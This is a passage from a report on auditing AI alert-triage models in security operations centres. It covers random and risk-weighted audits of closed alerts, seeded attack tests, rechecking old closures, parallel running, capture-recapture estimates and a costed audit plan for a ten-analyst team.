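AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1 and took 12.7 seconds, while Direct-Prompt cost less than two cents. In the example, switching from Direct-Prompt to AIDA would add $930 a day in model fees and about $2,600 in extra reviews, or roughly $1,400 for each additional attack found. That is well worth paying if a missed attack costs $100,000, but not if it costs $1,000.

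Error rates in practice would differ, since these come from one model and mostly from web scans. Field evidence is scarce for alert screening in general, and only a small number of the 87 main studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues tested a system in a working SOC. The Strategist and Judge without the Adversary look like a sensible start for a SOC that wants to try a second check. That version used less than half as many tokens as the full system and missed the fewest attacks in the component tests, although a difference of two attacks could easily be chance.

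## Audits of alerts already closed

A SOC has to investigate closed alerts again to find attacks that got past every check. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the 9,894 closed ones include four attacks. Auditors would have to review about 5,200 randomly chosen closed alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack.

### Random samples

If auditors review a share *f* of the closed alerts, each attack has a 1 − *f* chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all four are left out is about (1 − *f*)⁴. To reduce that chance to 5%, auditors must review 52.7% of the alerts, or 5,215, which costs about $130,000 at $25 a review. If they recognize only 80% of the attacks they open, they need about 6,500 reviews to have the same 5% chance of finding none.

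Finding no attacks in a small sample of closed alerts is weak evidence that the model misses few. If auditors find none in *n* alerts, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3/*n* of all closed alerts. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, so the 9,894 closed alerts could still include almost 100 attacks. The model escalated only six attacks, so a miss rate of 94% would be consistent with the audit.

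Several security companies already audit random samples of closed alerts using ISO 2859-1, a manufacturing standard that sets how many items to inspect from a batch and how many defects to tolerate. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes daily checks at the security company Expel. In its example, inspectors review 20 of about 500 alerts and accept up to four defects. If one of the 500 were a missed attack, the sample would include it only 4% of the time. Taken literally, the rule would also pass about 96% of days on which analysts mishandled 10% of alerts.

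Audits of closed alerts are better suited to finding common faults than rare ones. Expel's inspectors noticed that analysts investigated Amazon cloud activity inconsistently and made errors in typed reports, so the company automated both tasks.

The newest account, *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026), covers AI-supported cases and describes a system that the security company InfoGuard runs in its own SOC. Each week, software randomly selects cases for review against a checklist. Overlooking a serious incident is in the worst class of error, for which the tolerance is very small. Under this method, inspection increases when quality falls and decreases when quality stays high.

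Auditing fewer closed alerts after good results is risky when missed attacks are this rare among them. A random sample of 100 closed alerts from the example would contain no attacks 96% of the time. Five such samples would contain none 82% of the time, even though the model misses 40% of attacks.

Intezer, which sells AI triage, has its analysts review a random 5% of alerts. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports a margin of error below 2%. For a system with 98% accuracy, about 190 reviews would give that margin. But attacks make up only 0.04% of closed alerts in the example, so a 2% margin is about 50 times the share an auditor would be trying to measure.

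Dropzone AI also audits samples and lists recall (the share of attacks escalated) as a key measure. None of these accounts includes a miss rate.

### Sampling risky closures more heavily

An audit finds more attacks if it concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose 500 of the 9,894 closed alerts look risky, and they contain three of the four attacks. The SOC can afford 400 reviews:

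| Sample | Risky alerts reviewed | Other alerts reviewed | Chance of finding an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | About 20 | About 380 | 15% |
| Weighted | 200 | 200 | 79% |

The SOC then has to correct its estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose the weighted audit finds only one attack and it is in the risky group. Auditors reviewed 200 of the 500 alerts in that group, so the attack counts as 500/200 = 2.5 attacks. Without the correction, one attack in 400 reviews would suggest about 25 attacks among all the closed alerts.

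If the attack had come from the larger group, it would have counted as 47, because auditors reviewed only 200 of that group's 9,394 alerts. The corrected estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one audit. The larger group could still contain as many as 139 attacks even though auditors found none in their sample.

Closures based on searches that returned nothing are good candidates for the risky group. In ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1's closures of this kind were about twice as likely to be wrong as its other closures. Other candidates include alerts on important machines and alerts closed by citing an old ticket.

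InfoGuard sensibly samples critical cases much more often than others, but low-severity alerts need some reviews too. In *Alert fatigue is costing you*, Schonberg (2026) reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents in Intezer's data came from alerts first labeled low-severity or informational. The Hacker News (2026) estimates from this that an organization with 450,000 alerts a year would miss about 54 threats. The estimate works only if the 1% applies to about 5,400 confirmed incidents, since 1% of all alerts would be 4,500.

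### Seeded attacks

A SOC can measure its miss rate more directly with a seeded test, in which testers run known attack activity through the live systems and record what happens to the resulting alerts. Unlike a random audit, the test doesn't depend on finding rare attacks.

If the model misses none of 60 seeded attacks, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the limit rises to 7.7%. These limits apply only to attacks like the seeded ones, and the seeded attacks have to differ from one another, because 60 copies of the same password-guessing attack provide little more information than one.

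A test could work as follows:

1. Testers choose attacks that the organization is likely to face, including some that resemble routine work.
2. They carry out harmless versions on real accounts and machines, or replay recorded logs with new timestamps.
3. They keep the list of seeded attacks outside the systems that the model can search.
4. They record whether each attack raised an alert, whether its evidence reached the model, and what the model and any reviewer decided.
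5. A designated person stops the response before anyone disconnects a real machine, and removes the test tickets so that the model can't use them as precedents.

The measured share of missed attacks can be much higher when a test starts with the activity instead of the alerts. In Canale's simulation, 73 attacks started during the scored period, but the detection software raised alerts for only 39. Gemini 4 then closed every alert for 12 of those 39. In a test of the model alone, the loss rate would be 31% (12 of 39). In a test of the whole system, it would be 63% (46 of 73), because the 34 attacks that raised no alert would also count as lost.

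The test also needs clear scoring rules. Eight of the 49 alerts that Canale counted as false alarms involved an attack that had started before the scored period. For six of the 65 alerts about scored attacks, none of the events shown to the model came from the attack, so the model had little chance of recognizing it.

Scanner's *Our Test of AI in the SOC* (2025) shows that even one seeded attack can expose a problem. Scanner, which sells log search software, simulated three insiders who altered cloud functions and downloaded gigabytes of financial data. An agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools called the activity benign because the same users had regularly accessed audit logs.

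On a second attempt, the agent recognized the attack after a person asked whether the users were stealing data. The person already knew the answer, so an ordinary analyst might not have asked the same question. One case is also too few to estimate a useful miss rate.

A SOC should report results by attack type as well as in total, because one common type can dominate the total, as web scans did in the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues.

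### False threat images at airports

For decades, airports have run seeded tests by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the airport records the share of fake weapons that each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the false threats. They had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of the images. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those with a bag. Screeners may have found some threats because they looked fake, so the 88% could overstate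 how well they find real ones.

The researchers oversampled the images that screeners had missed. These made up a quarter of the sample but only about a tenth of the images at the airport, so the researchers corrected their results as a SOC would after a weighted audit.

Tests can also be hard to keep secret. In the United States, too, testers try to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, shows that when an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in earlier tests by local staff. Officials suspected that local testers had failed to keep their tests secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. Analysts could likewise learn to recognize the laptop or account that their colleagues use for tests.

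A test can become too easy over time if the items people miss are removed. At airports, officials may review an image that screeners often miss to see whether it is unrealistically difficult. That is reasonable, but a SOC that removed every attack its model missed would soon record a perfect score even if the model had not improved.

Planted threats can also keep people attentive, but only to similar threats. Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target they never planted. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) planted extra targets, increasing the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, so Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial.

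### Rechecking old closures

When researchers publish the addresses, files or methods an attacker used, a SOC can search its closed alerts for them to find verdicts that were wrong. In the 3CX case, a company that had dismissed the alert on March 22 could have found its mistake a week later, when CrowdStrike reported the attack.

Checking closed alerts against intrusions discovered later takes little work, but it finds only attacks that someone else has recognized. It therefore gives a minimum number of misses rather than a miss rate. It also requires old logs, so a SOC that deletes them after 90 days can't check an intrusion that comes to light after 183 days, the average time to identify a breach according to IBM.

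A SOC can also reexamine old alerts with a different kind of evidence. Intezer scanned computer memory in 82,000 investigations and found 2,600 active infections, according to The Hacker News. Endpoint security tools had already marked 51% of these infections, or about 1,300, as "mitigated". These wrong verdicts amount to 1.6% of the scans.

The total used to calculate the 1.6% includes machines without the "mitigated" label, so the figure isn't an error rate for that verdict. The errors came from endpoint tools, not language models, and Intezer sells the product that found them. Still, the result shows why auditors should look beyond the original ticket, since a ticket containing only the evidence that misled the model may mislead the auditor too.

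AI systems that audit tickets have the same problem. PwC says that teams usually sample about 10% of tickets, and it sells an agent that checks every ticket against the SOC's procedures. These checks can reveal skipped steps, but they can miss a wrong closure that was well documented and followed every procedure.

Running a newer triage model on old alerts would at least repeat the searches. At AIDA's 11 cents per alert, rechecking all 9,894 closures would cost about $1,100, compared with $247,350 for human review. People could then investigate the cases where the two models' verdicts differ, along with a random sample of the rest.

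### Running a model in parallel

Before letting a model close alerts, a SOC can run it alongside its analysts, who triage as usual without seeing the model's verdicts. The SOC then counts the alerts that the analysts confirmed as attacks but the model would have closed. It can also investigate alerts that the analysts closed but the model would have escalated, which may reveal attacks the analysts missed.

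The result will probably understate the model's miss rate, because it leaves out attacks the analysts missed. In the earlier example with two kinds of attack, the model missed 20% of all attacks but only 16.6% of those the human reviewer caught, because most of those were conspicuous. Parallel running can also take a long time. A SOC that confirms one attack a week would need more than a year to collect 60.

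### Estimating how many attacks nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A SOC could do the same with two independent ways of detecting attacks:

total attacks ≈ caught by A × caught by B / caught by both

Suppose the triage model catches 80 attacks and a separate team searching the network catches 60, including 48 that the model also caught. The model therefore caught 80% of the attacks the team found. If it caught the same share of all attacks, there were about 100 in total. The model and the team found 92 between them, so both missed about eight.

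This estimate assumes that an attack missed by one method is no harder for the other to catch. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a target, a second person tends to miss it too. If the same is true in a SOC, the estimate will be too low.

In the example with two kinds of attack, the model catches 800 of 1,000 attacks, the reviewer catches 830, and both catch 692. The formula gives a total of 960, which would leave about 22 attacks unseen, but the real number is 62. Estimating the two kinds separately would give the right total, but only if the SOC could tell them apart and had caught enough of each.

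The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. If one method catches six attacks, the other catches five, and three of these are the same, the estimated total is ten. If only two are the same, it rises to 15. For most SOCs, the estimate is more useful as a warning that attacks are being missed than as a measure of how many.

### Hiding the verdict from auditors

Auditors should judge an alert before they see the model's verdict. Otherwise they may agree with it, as many analysts did in Bono's phishing trial. They should start with the original alert and do their own searches, then compare their findings with the model's report.

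If an audit includes only alerts that the model closed, auditors will know the model's verdict even when it is hidden. The SOC should mix in escalated alerts and known attacks. It can also use the known attacks to measure what share of attacks the auditors miss. If they recognize 80%, the SOC should divide its estimate of the attacks the model missed by 0.8.

Published evaluations don't always hide the model's verdict from reviewers. In *WARDEN*, a master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Zane tested a triage agent on 60 real alerts and reported that analysts were satisfied with 90% of its investigations. The analysts gave feedback on a dashboard that displayed the agent's verdict and reasoning, so the 90% isn't an independent measure of accuracy. Intezer's users also see verdicts before rating them with a thumbs up or down, although these ratings supplement the company's random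 audits.

### An audit plan for a team of ten

Suppose a SOC has ten analysts and receives 1,000 alerts a day. Its model closes 900 of them, or 27,000 in a 30-day month. The SOC sets aside 10% of the analysts' time for audits, which is 160 hours a month, or $12,000 at the earlier rate of $75 an hour.

| Monthly task | Number | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review risky closures | 200 of 1,000 | 67 |
| Review other closures | 100 of 26,000 | 33 |
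| Review escalated alerts and known attacks mixed into the audit | 30 | 10 |
| Run seeded attacks | 20 | 40 |
| Recheck old closures against new threat reports | As needed | 10 |

For the first three months, the model runs in parallel and closes nothing. The SOC uses this time to run 60 varied seeded attacks and practice the blind review on alerts the model would have closed. The SOC then allows automatic closure only for alert types on which the model has done well enough, given the harm a miss would cause.

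If one alert in 1,000 is an attack and the model misses 20% of attacks, it would close 18 attacks in three months. If two-thirds of those are among the risky closures and auditors recognize 80% of the attacks they open, the auditors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one and would find about two on average. Each attack found in the risky group would represent 6.25 attacks the model missed, after correcting for the sampling and for attacks the auditors fail to recognize.

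The seeded attacks would measure the miss rate more precisely. The model would miss about 12 of 60, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 32%. If the model missed none of them but auditors still found real attacks it had missed, the seeded attacks were probably too easy or of the wrong kind. The testers should then add versions of the attacks the auditors found.

Three months of this work costs $36,000. If a miss costs $100,000, finding two attacks in time to stop them would save $200,000. If a miss costs only $1,000, the SOC should do much less auditing.

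When the audit finds a missed attack, the SOC stops automatic closure for that type of alert, searches for similar closures, and tests the fix with new seeded attacks. One person in the SOC should be responsible for making sure these steps are completed, because GAO found that nobody tracked whether American airports followed the recommendations they received after covert tests.

All ten analysts should take turns as auditors, which also gives them practice at investigating without the model. The SOC shouldn't use the results to rank them, since 20 seeded attacks a month is only two per person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) found that even airports need to pool many results to judge one screener fairly.
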